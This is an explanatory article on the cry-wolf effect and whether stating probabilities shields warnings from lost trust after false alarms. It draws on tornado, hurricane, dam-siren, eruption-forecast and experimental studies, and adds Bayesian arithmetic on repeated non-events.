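# Do stated probabilities protect warnings from the cry-wolf effect?

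## The cry-wolf effect and the case for stating probabilities

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's trust in warnings, or in their response to them, after false alarms. Forecasters and emergency managers worry about it because people who have learned to ignore warnings may ignore the one that matters. One proposed remedy is to state how likely a flood is, say 20%, instead of announcing that it is coming. The idea is that the forecaster then loses less credibility if no flood occurs. Most of the research on this idea concerns weather and natural hazards, though people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice of wording.

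The cry-wolf effect is named after Aesop's fable about a boy minding sheep who keeps shouting that there is a wolf. Each time, the farmers run to help and find none. When a wolf does come, they ignore him, and it eats the whole flock. The Greek moral is that nobody believes a liar, even one who is telling the truth. Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) covers the psychology of the effect under the name "false alarm effect". It has separate chapters on the probability of the threat and on attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm.

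Officials take the cry-wolf effect seriously. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, gives an example from the days before Hurricane Sandy reached the north-eastern United States in October 2012. A resident told reporters that people would tune out because of all the earlier false alarms. In its own warning, the US National Weather Service pleaded with anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution.

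The fable fits a weather service badly, however, because the boy lied, whereas an honest forecaster can still raise many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, suggest that the traditional moral may be too hard even on the boy, whose mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. In 2003 about three in four US tornado warnings were false alarms, according to Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), and the National Weather Service's target for 2010 was still 70%. Engineers deliberately build alarms with similar records for aircraft, factories and hospitals. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set the alarm to go off at the slightest deviation, so that it misses as few critical events as possible.

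Wellington had an honest warning of this sort in June 2026, when authorities in the New Zealand capital declared a state of emergency and ordered evacuations ahead of a powerful swell. Hundreds of people left, damage was limited, and commentators in the news and on social media asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, point out that the swell was extreme, with one buoy recording a wave of around 10 metres. Flooding on shore depended on the tide, the local shape of the coast and seabed, and small changes in the storm, which the models captured only in part.

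### What counts as a false alarm

The Wellington warning came true as a warning of large waves but largely did not as a warning of flooded houses. Nobody can score a warning without first deciding which event, place and time it covered.

A forecaster either issues a binary warning or stays silent, and gives no likelihood. A probabilistic warning states the numerical chance of a defined event in a defined place and time. The definition matters as much as the number because, as LeClerc (2014) notes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a doctoral dissertation in psychology, people can take a "30% chance of rain" to mean rain for 30% of the time, over 30% of the area, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. If the event warned about does not occur, the outcome is called a non-event.

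A binary warning can turn out in four ways. The counts below come from John Finley's American tornado forecasts of 1884, a teaching example in *Finley Tornados*, from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research. The costs follow Stephenson's *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (2025) and assume that people protect themselves whenever there is a warning and never otherwise. C is the cost of protecting, and L is the loss from an event that catches people unprotected.

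| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 28 (cost C) | False alarm: 72 (cost C) |
| **No warning** | Miss: 23 (loss L) | Correct silence: 2,680 (no cost) |

The false alarm ratio is the share of issued warnings that ended in a non-event. For Finley's tornado warnings it was 72 out of 100, or 72%. The false alarm rate, in Stephenson's usage, is the share of non-events for which there had been a warning, which was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. The two are often confused. Roulston and Smith write "false alarm rate" and mean the ratio, and in 2009 *Weather and Forecasting* printed a *Corrigendum* titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?". For rare events the rate can be tiny while the ratio is very high, and the ratio is what people who receive the warnings experience. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic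 pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

### Trust, compliance and decision quality

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Wiczorek and Meyer, for instance, had users of an alarm system rate their trust in it on a five-point scale. Compliance is a behaviour, namely taking the action that a warning recommends. Wiczorek and Meyer use a separate term, reliance, for doing nothing while the alarm is silent. Trust and compliance can each occur without the other. For example, a shopkeeper may believe a flood forecast completely and still not lay sandbags, because laying them would cost more than the likely flood damage.

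Decision quality is how close a person's choices come to those with the best expected result, regardless of the actual outcome. Suppose that protection costs $1,000 and an unprotected event costs $5,000. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of $2,000 if the chance of the event is 40%, but only $600 if the chance is 12%. It is therefore a poor choice in the first case and a good one in the second, whether or not the event happens. LeClerc scores decisions this way and adds that high compliance is not good in itself, because compliance scores measure how closely people follow advice, whether the advice is good or bad.

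Trust can also be performance-based or relational. Performance-based trust, also called calculative trust, depends on how good a source's information has been. Relational trust depends on the source's perceived motives and values. Aesop's farmers had reason to withdraw relational trust because the boy was deceiving them. A weather service whose tornado warnings are mostly false alarms risks losing performance-based trust. It may also lose relational trust if someone uses those false alarms to question its motives.

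That happened in New Zealand in April 2026, when ex-tropical cyclone Vaianu approached the North Island. Some councils in the Hawke's Bay region declared local emergencies, but one mayor refused, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues describe the overall effect as closer to "institutional trust fatigue" than to fatigue with warnings. Stating a probability directly affects how people can judge a source's record. It is harder to see how it would counter a charge of bureaucratic overreach, except perhaps by making the source look candid.

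### Why good warnings often fail to come true

The cost-loss model explains why an honest and competent source will keep giving warnings that end in nothing. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to work by the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. A person can protect against an event at a cost C, and pays it whether or not the event occurs. Without protection, the event brings a loss L. If the probability of the event is p, the two options compare as follows:

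- protecting costs C for certain;
- not protecting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages p × L.

Protecting is cheaper on average when C < p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

**protect when p > C/L**

The ratio C/L is the cost-loss threshold, which Roulston and Smith calculate for the fable. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The threshold is therefore 10%. The boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, and the villagers should tolerate as many as nine false alarms in ten. In the fable, they stop responding when around two in three alarms are false.

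Suppose protection costs $1,000 and an event without protection causes a loss of $5,000, the amounts LeClerc used in one of a series of road-salting experiments. The threshold for protecting is then 20%. Over 100 days that each have exactly a 20% chance of the event, protecting every day costs $100,000. Never protecting leads to 20 losses of $5,000, which is also $100,000. If the chance is any higher, protecting is the better policy. Yet 100 warnings issued at exactly 20% would include 80 false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 80%, even though the forecaster's probabilities are perfect.

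The false-alarm ratio for a forecaster with a 20% threshold would be lower than 80%, because some warnings go out at 50% or 90%. Roulston and Smith give the formula for the case in which every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. With a threshold of 20%, the average probability behind a warning is 60%, so 40% of warnings are false alarms. For severe events, high probabilities seldom come up, so most warnings go out at probabilities not far above the threshold and the ratio is closer to 80%.

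The rule minimises average cost, so someone who worries more about one ruinous month than about a high average has reason to accept still more false alarms. Stephenson works through an example of a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a cost-loss threshold of 10% and a moderately skilful forecasting system. The average loss is lowest when about 8% of hazard-free days get a warning, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest when about 23% do. Moving from the first rate to the second raises the false alarm ratio from somewhat over 80% to about 90%.

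Thresholds also differ between users. A hospital that can start its generators cheaply might want to act at a 2% chance, while a café that would lose a day's takings might sensibly wait for 50%. A binary warning imposes one threshold on both. Roulston and Smith argue that any forecaster who issues one is making assumptions about users' cost-loss ratios and their tolerance for false alarms. They conclude that forecasters should either state and justify those assumptions or issue only probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs.

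### The argument for probabilities

The case for probabilities as a defence against the cry-wolf effect rests on four premises.

1. False alarms weaken trust in later warnings, or response to them.
2. A non-event counts less against a stated probability than against a flat warning.
3. People who are told the number decide at least as well as people who are not.
4. The stated numbers are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies: events with a stated chance of 20% occur about 20% of the time.

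If the first two are true, stating probabilities preserves trust that warnings without them would lose. The other two affect whether that trust is worth preserving.

Barnes and colleagues question Premise 1, which they call conventional wisdom. If false alarms do little damage, there is little for stated probabilities to repair, though they may have other merits.

The logic behind premise 2 is that a dry day makes "There will be a flood tomorrow" false but not "There is a 20% chance of a flood tomorrow", which implies that a dry day is more likely. LeClerc expects a mismatch between forecast and outcome to seem "less wrong" to users who saw a probability, since the forecaster admitted in advance that an exact prediction was impossible. Mackie compares this to insuring a house, which isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. But premise 2 is about how people react, and they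 may not follow this logic. In an online story, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist anyway.

Premise 3 requires only that stating a probability not make decisions worse. For the person with a $1,000 cost and a $5,000 loss, a 25% chance is reason enough to act, but that person may take it as permission to stay at home. LeClerc worries that low probabilities in particular might not cause enough concern to prompt precautions. But a number also lets the hospital and the café each apply their own threshold, which a flat warning does not. If the number improves decisions, that is a separate argument for stating probabilities, and it would hold even if the cry-wolf effect did not exist.

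Without premise 4, the remedy would protect unreliable sources. A source that keeps announcing a 20% chance of events that occur 2% of the time ought to lose trust, and the public is worse off if the number prevents that. A single outcome can't show that such a source is miscalibrated, so checking calibration requires collecting many forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how often the event occurred. LeClerc prepared 60 temperature forecasts for an experiment, which were too few to check each percentage separately, so they were checked in bands. On days with a stated freezing chance between 10% and 16%, it froze about 11% of the time. Daily weather provides enough forecasts for this kind of check, but rare disasters do not.

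### Level effects and slope effects

Suppose that people who see probabilities report more trust than people who see flat warnings. Two patterns could explain the difference. With a level effect, probabilities raise trust by a similar amount however many errors there are. With a slope effect, probabilities reduce the trust lost with each further error. The invented figures below show trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

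| False alarms so far | Flat warnings | Probabilities: level effect | Probabilities: slope effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| 4 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 50 | 60 | 65 |

Each false alarm lowers trust in the source of flat warnings by five points. Under the level effect, a source that states probabilities also loses five points per false alarm, but it starts ten points higher, so it falls to any given level of trust two false alarms later. Under the slope effect, it loses two and a half points per false alarm.

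Strictly speaking, only a slope effect protects warnings from the cry-wolf effect, which is the loss that follows a false alarm. A level effect is still worth having, but it leaves that loss as large as it was. It could arise simply because people find numbers more informative or more frank, without any change in how they react to a non-event. Premise 2 is a claim about non-events, so it predicts a slope effect. LeClerc hypothesized a slope effect in the road-salting experiments, expecting probabilities to lessen the drop in trust as the forecasts became less accurate.

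A researcher cannot distinguish the two patterns with a single measurement. After four false alarms, trust is 70 in both columns for probabilities and 60 for flat warnings, so measuring it only at that point would show the same ten-point advantage in either case. To find a slope effect, an experimenter has to vary the number or size of the errors as well as the wording, and check whether the gap between the groups widens as the errors increase.

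## Evidence from real disasters and warning services

Most field evidence on premise 1, that false alarms weaken trust or response, comes from American tornado warnings. The National Weather Service records which warnings were false alarms. Researchers have compared those records with casualty figures and with surveys of people who receive the warnings, and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Deaths and injuries from tornadoes

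Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 to test whether a tornado kills and injures more people in an area where a larger share of past warnings were false (the false alarm ratio). They used a regression to estimate how casualties vary with this ratio while holding other measured conditions constant. Those conditions included tornado frequency, tornado intensity and the length of advance warning, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) in *Cry Wolf Effect*.

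When the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between areas, expected tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when Simmons and Sutter calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

Simmons and Sutter, however, inferred the weaker response from casualties without observing anyone ignoring a warning, and they acknowledged that this is an indirect measure. Places with many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, point out that forecast accuracy probably varies with where people live, as do income, background risk and attitudes to risk. The south-eastern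 states, for example, have many mobile homes, which is part of the reason most American tornado deaths occur there. In the counties that Lim and colleagues studied in that region, the false alarm ratio averaged 87% to 88%, well above the national figure of about 75%. A simple comparison of regions would therefore link false alarms to deaths even if everybody always took shelter. A regression can correct for such differences, but only for those that the researchers measured and included.

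After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters responded by waiting for more evidence before issuing a warning. Between 2011 and 2015, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that had a warning fell from 75% to 58% and the average notice fell from 15 minutes to eight.

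That was a lot to give up for three percentage points. Simmons told the Monitor that there was merit in reducing false alarms, but he and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and length of notice affect casualties about equally. They had concluded that the Service could not reduce casualties by trading detection for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. However, some of the tornadoes the Service missed were weak ones, which rarely kill.

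### What people do when a warning comes

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households between 2008 and 2010 in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews about 17 weather events, all within a month of the event. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over roughly the previous three years.

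People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The coefficients reported by Trainor and colleagues imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. If 70% of people took some protective action in one county, about 66% would do so in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

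Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms reduce protective behaviour, but urged caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties. Everyone interviewed about the same event shares one county false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different values of it. The events ranged from a false alarm in Denver to violent tornadoes in Kansas and Oklahoma, but the regression did not control for storm strength. If the counties with low ratios had more frightening storms, people there would have sheltered more even if false alarms had no effect.

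Lim and colleagues did not find the effect in a much larger sample. In the summer of 2016, they surveyed 4,162 people across 12 south-eastern states in four online surveys. Two surveys covered people in mobile homes, who are especially vulnerable to tornadoes. Participants reported whether they had taken action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies, after a tornado alert. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in their county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether they had acted.

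Imprecision alone does not explain the null result in the first pair of surveys. The standard error implies that a false-alarm ratio ten points higher went with odds of acting between 3% lower and 15% higher. An 18% reduction, as in the telephone interviews, lies well outside that range. However, participants may have been recalling events from long ago, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm, which left less variation from which to detect an effect.

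Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, measured trust as well as response. Their 2013 conference abstract with the same main title describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, matched to warning records. The 2015 paper reports that people who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. This is the sequence that premise 1 describes, from errors to lower trust to weaker response. But the first step starts from the errors people perceived, and the last rests on what they said they would do.

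### Actual and perceived false alarms

The three survey projects differ most in what they imply about actual and perceived errors.

| | Errors in the official record | Errors as people perceive them |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | More false alarms, less protective action | No clear link with action |
| Lim and colleagues | No clear link with action | More false alarms, more protective action |
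| Ripberger and colleagues | Partly explain what people perceive | More errors, less trust and a weaker stated response |

The two columns can differ because people have little idea of the official false-alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues' participants estimated it at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the ratio in their own county. Of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, 65% rated the frequency of local false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had official ratios above 50%.

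This ignorance is understandable. Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service broadcasts its warnings widely but has no mechanism for telling the public afterwards that one was a false alarm. Residents would also struggle to learn the false alarm ratio from experience. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and a resident who missed a few of them, or never heard whether a tornado followed, could not work it out.

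People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and some of them spoke of being lied to. About 7% described a test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. People may also decide that a tornado warning was false before it has expired, if no tornado appears soon. This is one possible explanation for earlier work by Simmons and Sutter, described by Black and Ashley (2011), in which notice of up to about 15 minutes reduced casualties, while longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all.

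The survey questions add to the confusion because both Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Suppose one county has had 20 warnings, ten of them false, and another has had four, all false. Residents of the first county could correctly report more frequent false alarms, even though its false alarm ratio is 50% and the second county's is 100%.

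Cause and effect may also run opposite to the way premise 1 assumes. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers perceived fewer false alarms, and suspected that trust and perception influence each other. People who already dislike the weather service may remember its errors better, which would produce the pattern in Ripberger and colleagues' survey without any cry-wolf effect. A similar reversal might explain Lim and colleagues' odd finding that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act. People who take shelter at every warning have more reason to notice when nothing happens.

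The actual false-alarm ratio could still affect people's behaviour even if they can't state it. A person may gradually stop going to the basement, or copy neighbours who have stopped, and still give a researcher a low estimate of the ratio. Trainor and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the 17 counties differed in some other way.

Stating a 30% chance is meant to make people see a non-event as a reasonable warning that did not come true. Two in five of Trainor and colleagues' interviewees already saw false alarms that way. In a regression that controlled for other differences, they were no more likely to have taken protective action than those who thought false alarms unjustified. Persuading people that a false alarm was reasonable may therefore improve their response to warnings less than the argument for probabilities suggests.

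Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect them, and 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would be more likely to second-guess future warnings. Many reported feeling relieved and grateful when a tornado did not come, and no angrier than during the warning. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, which could be dangerous when the average notice is only eight minutes.

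### Hurricane evacuations

A false alarm for a hurricane disrupts a family far more than one for a tornado, because they may have to drive for hours and pay for a hotel rather than spend half an hour in a basement. If wasted effort makes people ignore the next warning, the cry-wolf effect should be easy to find among hurricane evacuees.

In *Hurricane Evacuation Behavior*, Baker (1991) reported that many people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied how people responded to repeated evacuation orders. Trainor and colleagues cite their work among several studies in which earlier false alarms did not significantly change people's decisions about protecting themselves.

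This is good evidence against a general collapse in response, but it probably understates smaller losses. People who evacuated once are more inclined than others to evacuate, and saying they would go again is easier than going. Hurricane warnings also have an advantage over tornado warnings because a storm that turns away from one town is visible on television for days and often hits another, so evacuees can see that the danger was real.

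### The sirens at Carnation

The Tolt Dam, which belongs to the city of Seattle, stands upstream of Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State. If the dam failed, a wave 30 feet high could sweep through the town, and residents would have an hour at most to leave. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that the town's warning siren had been tested every Wednesday at noon for decades. On a Tuesday in July 2020, the siren sounded for more than 40 minutes, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. People fled, and traffic blocked the roads. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident.

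Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. After the sixth in the series, in August 2023, Carnation declared a state of emergency to press Seattle to repair the system. Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first one, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and that waiting was probably the wrong decision. The mayor described driving to the evacuation site when the siren sounded, and said nobody else came.

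This is the cry-wolf effect, though the evidence is anecdotal. Some people may have evacuated without using the empty evacuation site, since most of the traffic on the first day had headed west, out of town. The director of the local senior centre, by contrast, said that the false alarms had left its staff better prepared to evacuate.

Carnation differs from tornado-prone areas in ways that might make the cry-wolf effect stronger. Each alarm presented a catastrophe as a fact, and no dam failure had ever occurred, so there were no correct alarms to weigh against the false ones. A stated probability could not have helped, because the false alarms came from faulty equipment and not from a forecaster who had judged that the dam had, say, a 5% chance of failing. The town needed a siren that worked. Seattle installed a new system in October 2023, but it was too quiet at first, and the eighth false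 alarm came in March 2024.

### Experiments with money at stake

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. An experimenter can do so by assigning false alarms to participants at random, and can also pay participants according to their choices so that careless answers cost them money.

In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) had farmers play games that mimicked real farming decisions. The farmers used forecasts that stated probabilities and earned money according to how well they chose. Those who experienced false alarms came to think the forecasts less accurate and made worse decisions in later rounds. They were also willing to pay less for a real weather forecast service, as measured by a method that gives people no reason to misstate what they would pay. Brief interventions to help farmers understand probability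 had only a limited effect on decisions, and false alarms weakened that effect.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran a larger online experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants went through ten imaginary seasons. They had 500 points, worth £5, in each season and would lose them all if the season was extreme and they had no protection. Before each season they saw a forecast such as "70% extreme, 30% normal". If the stated chance of an extreme season was 60% or more, the forecast also carried a warning. They then stated the most they would pay for protection. At the end they received a payment based on their choice in one season, which the computer picked at random.

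One group received accurate forecasts throughout. Another received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger during the first nine seasons, so 58% of its warnings were false alarms, compared with about 25% in the accurate group. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast. Among people who saw a warning that season, the accurate group offered an average of 330 points for protection, and the false-alarm group offered 305. This cry-wolf effect was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation, but persistent. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced spending in the tenth about as much as false alarms in seasons seven to nine.

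Participants in the false-alarm group lost less confidence in the warnings than the record would have justified. The warnings stated an average chance of about 70% that an extreme season would follow, but the experiment was designed so that one followed only about 44% of them. Someone who cared only about average winnings would pay up to 363 points for protection after a typical accurate warning, and only about 218 if warnings came true 44% of the time. Nine seasons are too few to learn that rate precisely, so a sensible participant would have cut spending by less than the full 145 points, but the actual cut was only 25 points.

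Participants in the false-alarm group also kept using the stated probabilities. Their spending rose with the probability almost exactly as steeply as in the accurate group, and the stated probability affected spending more than the history of errors did. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues take this as an argument for communicating probabilities. The result shows that people can still use a stated probability to make decisions after many false alarms, but it cannot show that stating probabilities preserved trust, because no group received warnings without them.

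A third group received forecasts that often understated the danger, so extreme seasons frequently arrived without a warning. These participants spent more than the accurate group even when a warning did come, 349 points against 330. Missed events made them more cautious, while false alarms made the other group less cautious. At the end, both groups with inaccurate forecasts reported less trust than the accurate group, so lower trust went with less protection in one group and more in the other.

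In both experiments, people responded badly to false alarms even though the forecasts stated probabilities, so stating a probability evidently does not eliminate the cry-wolf effect. However, the probabilities were badly calibrated in at least Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, which made some loss of confidence the correct response. Laboratory experiments with weather forecasts have also found a cry-wolf effect, generally a modest one.

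### Services that already state probabilities

Several public services have stated probabilities for years. The US National Weather Service has given the chance of rain as a percentage since the 1960s. The National Hurricane Center publishes the chance of damaging winds at particular places, and the US Geological Survey publishes the chance of further earthquakes after a large one. The European Flood Awareness System supplies flood probabilities to national authorities.

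The survival of probabilistic rain and hurricane forecasts shows that a service can state probabilities to the public and keep operating, but it is weak evidence that the format protects trust. Rain forecasts are a poor guide to disasters because a wrong decision usually leads to nothing worse than getting wet, and because people see hundreds of outcomes a year. In a hurricane, people receive the probabilities alongside binary warnings and evacuation orders. If they stay at home next time, it is hard to tell which message they stopped trusting.

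Research on eruption forecasts shows how much can depend on whether stated probabilities protect warnings from the cry-wolf effect. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested machine-learning forecasts against past records from five volcanoes. The models estimate the likelihood of an eruption from seismic data, and the test supposed that authorities would close or evacuate the area whenever the estimate passed a chosen threshold. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption in 2019 killed 22 people, the researchers assumed that each false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million, so a missed eruption costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. On these assumptions, acting on the forecasts would have reduced total costs over the monitoring period by 36%.

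At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, the estimated reduction was about 90%, with 40 false alarms. The benefit depends on people still leaving the mountain after that many false alarms. Ardid and colleagues say that more precautionary thresholds make sense provided the authorities can maintain compliance and trust, but they did not measure either.

The Ontake figures also show why a service should not simply publish a model's output as a probability. The alert threshold was 0.80, so if the outputs had been calibrated, at least 80% of alerts should have been followed by an eruption. Instead, there were 40 false alarms and only one eruption. People told each time that the chance of an eruption was 80% would have had good reason to stop believing that figure.

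Researchers know much more about how people interpret forecast probabilities than about how trust changes when the event in a real warning doesn't happen. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), a living systematic review by Ripberger and colleagues, covers research on how people understand and use these probabilities.

No published study appears to have compared how people's trust changes over a series of real non-events when some receive binary warnings and others receive probabilities. Such a study is difficult because national services usually send everyone the same kind of message. If a service changes its format for the whole country at once, any change in trust could equally come from better forecasts, a quiet season or a memorable disaster. A service could make the comparison by introducing probabilities in some districts before others and surveying the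 same residents after each warning.

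## What a non-event shows about a stated probability

Premise 2 is that a non-event counts less against a stated probability than against a flat warning. Kat Woods wrote *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* in 2022 to show that this can be logically true and an audience may still not reason that way. A boy cries that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find no wolf and call him an alarmist. The next day only some of them come, and again they find no wolf. The boy protests that he never said there was one, and that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all.

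If the boy's 5% estimate was right, there was a 90% chance that no wolf would come on either day. The villagers gave up on him because of the outcome his estimate had made most likely. Woods's moral is that people should expect many false alarms before an improbable catastrophe, and should not treat them as strong evidence that the danger isn't real.

Several readers of the parable objected in the comments that the villagers had no reason to trust the boy's 5% estimate. He had no record of successful forecasts, and one commenter asked how he knew that the chance was 5% and not 0.001%. Another pointed out that a boy who wants attention can choose a number high enough to make people run but too low for anyone to hold him accountable. A third suggested asking him for predictions that could be checked sooner. For example, if a pack of large wolves is likely to attack tonight, there may already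 be dead sheep by noon.

The boy also failed to explain why 5% was enough to act on. Roulston and Smith's threshold for the original fable, in which only sheep are at stake, is 10%, so villagers who heard "5%" would have been right to stay in bed. Woods's wolf eats the whole village, which makes the threshold far lower, but the boy mentions the stakes only after people have begun to ignore him, and then in terms of expected value. One commenter thought he should have claimed separately that there was a 5% chance of a wolf and that 5% was dangerous enough to justify turning out. The commenter also thought he should have given the villagers a way to check his reasoning on each claim.

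Michael Plant, another commenter, distinguished a boy who announces a 5% chance of a wolf from a boy who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%. Villagers would understandably start ignoring the boy who shouts, as people ignore car alarms, but they could also learn what his shout means. Someone who knows that three in four tornado warnings are false alarms can treat each warning as a 25% chance. A non-event then gives them no more reason to be disappointed than if the forecaster had stated that figure. Stating a probability therefore protects a source's credibility only among people who would otherwise take its warnings to mean more than they do. Those people may well be the majority, since residents of tornado-prone areas know little about the real false alarm ratio.

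### The arithmetic of repeated non-events

Suppose the boy puts the chance of a wolf at 5% in every warning, and a sceptical neighbour thinks the true figure is 1%. Twenty warnings then pass without a wolf. The chance of that is 0.95^20, or 36%, if the boy is right, and 0.99^20, or 82%, if the neighbour is right. Twenty non-events are therefore about 2.3 times as probable if the neighbour is right, which is weak evidence for the neighbour's figure.

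A villager who first thought the two figures equally plausible would have expected a wolf after 3% of warnings. After 20 non-events, that villager should be about 70% confident in the neighbour's figure and expect a wolf after about 2.2% of warnings. Few people with good reason to turn out at 3% would have good reason to stay at home at 2.2%.

For the evidence to favour the neighbour by 20 to 1, the number of non-events, n, has to satisfy:

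**(0.99 / 0.95)ⁿ ≥ 20**

This requires about 73 non-events in a row, or six years of monthly warnings. The calculation assumes that each warning is a separate trial. Twenty warnings about the same storm would count as far fewer than 20 trials.

Non-events discredit high stated probabilities much more easily than low ones. The table gives the chance that every warning in a run ends in a non-event if the stated probability is correct.

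| Stated probability | 3 warnings | 10 warnings | 20 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | practically zero |

If a flat warning implies a 90% chance, the chance of three non-events in a row is only 1 in 1,000. Anyone who read the warnings that way has very good reason to think the source exaggerates, but three non-events after warnings of 5% give almost no reason to think so. Premise 2 is therefore logically correct, and the protection is very strong for low probabilities.

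A non-event does count against people who sound certain. Towards the end of the parable, Woods describes people who say that something will definitely cause a disaster very soon, and asks readers not to write them off when it doesn't. A commenter replied that such people are in effect claiming a 95% chance, not 5%, so a non-event does contradict them. The commenter was right, because a non-event has only a 5% chance of happening if the 95% claim is correct.

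A low stated probability takes many warnings to refute, but it takes roughly as many to vindicate. Only a wolf favours the boy's 5% over the neighbour's 1%, and each one does so by 5 to 1. If the boy's figure is right, 73 warnings should bring three or four wolves. With three, the whole record favours him by about 7 to 1, and with four by about 36 to 1. In the parable, however, the village does not survive the first wolf, so it could never collect such a record.

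A source that only states low probabilities could therefore be careful or reckless, and its audience would have trouble telling which for years. The blog post *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that most of the dangers a careful person warns about should turn out not to happen, but that alarmists could use this to excuse any number of false alarms. The post recommends collecting many predictions by the same person or movement and scoring them all. This works best for a source that also forecasts more common events. A boy who gave odds on foxes and stray dogs could build up a record within a season, although his accuracy about foxes would be only indirect evidence of his accuracy about wolves.

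### Blame after a non-event

People do not usually do this arithmetic. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Suppose someone offers you $10 if a die lands on four and asks for $1 if it doesn't. You will lose five times out of six, but you should accept, because the bet is worth 83 cents on average. Regretting the bet because you lost would be outcome bias. Warning people about an improbable disaster is a similar bet, except that other people bear the loss if the disaster doesn't happen, and they may blame the person who persuaded them to act.

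*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) examined this blame and the fear of it in ten studies with 5,342 participants. People judged a decision to warn as less justifiable if the danger did not occur than if it did. Judges and lawyers showed the same bias, although their work requires them to assess what a person could reasonably have known beforehand.

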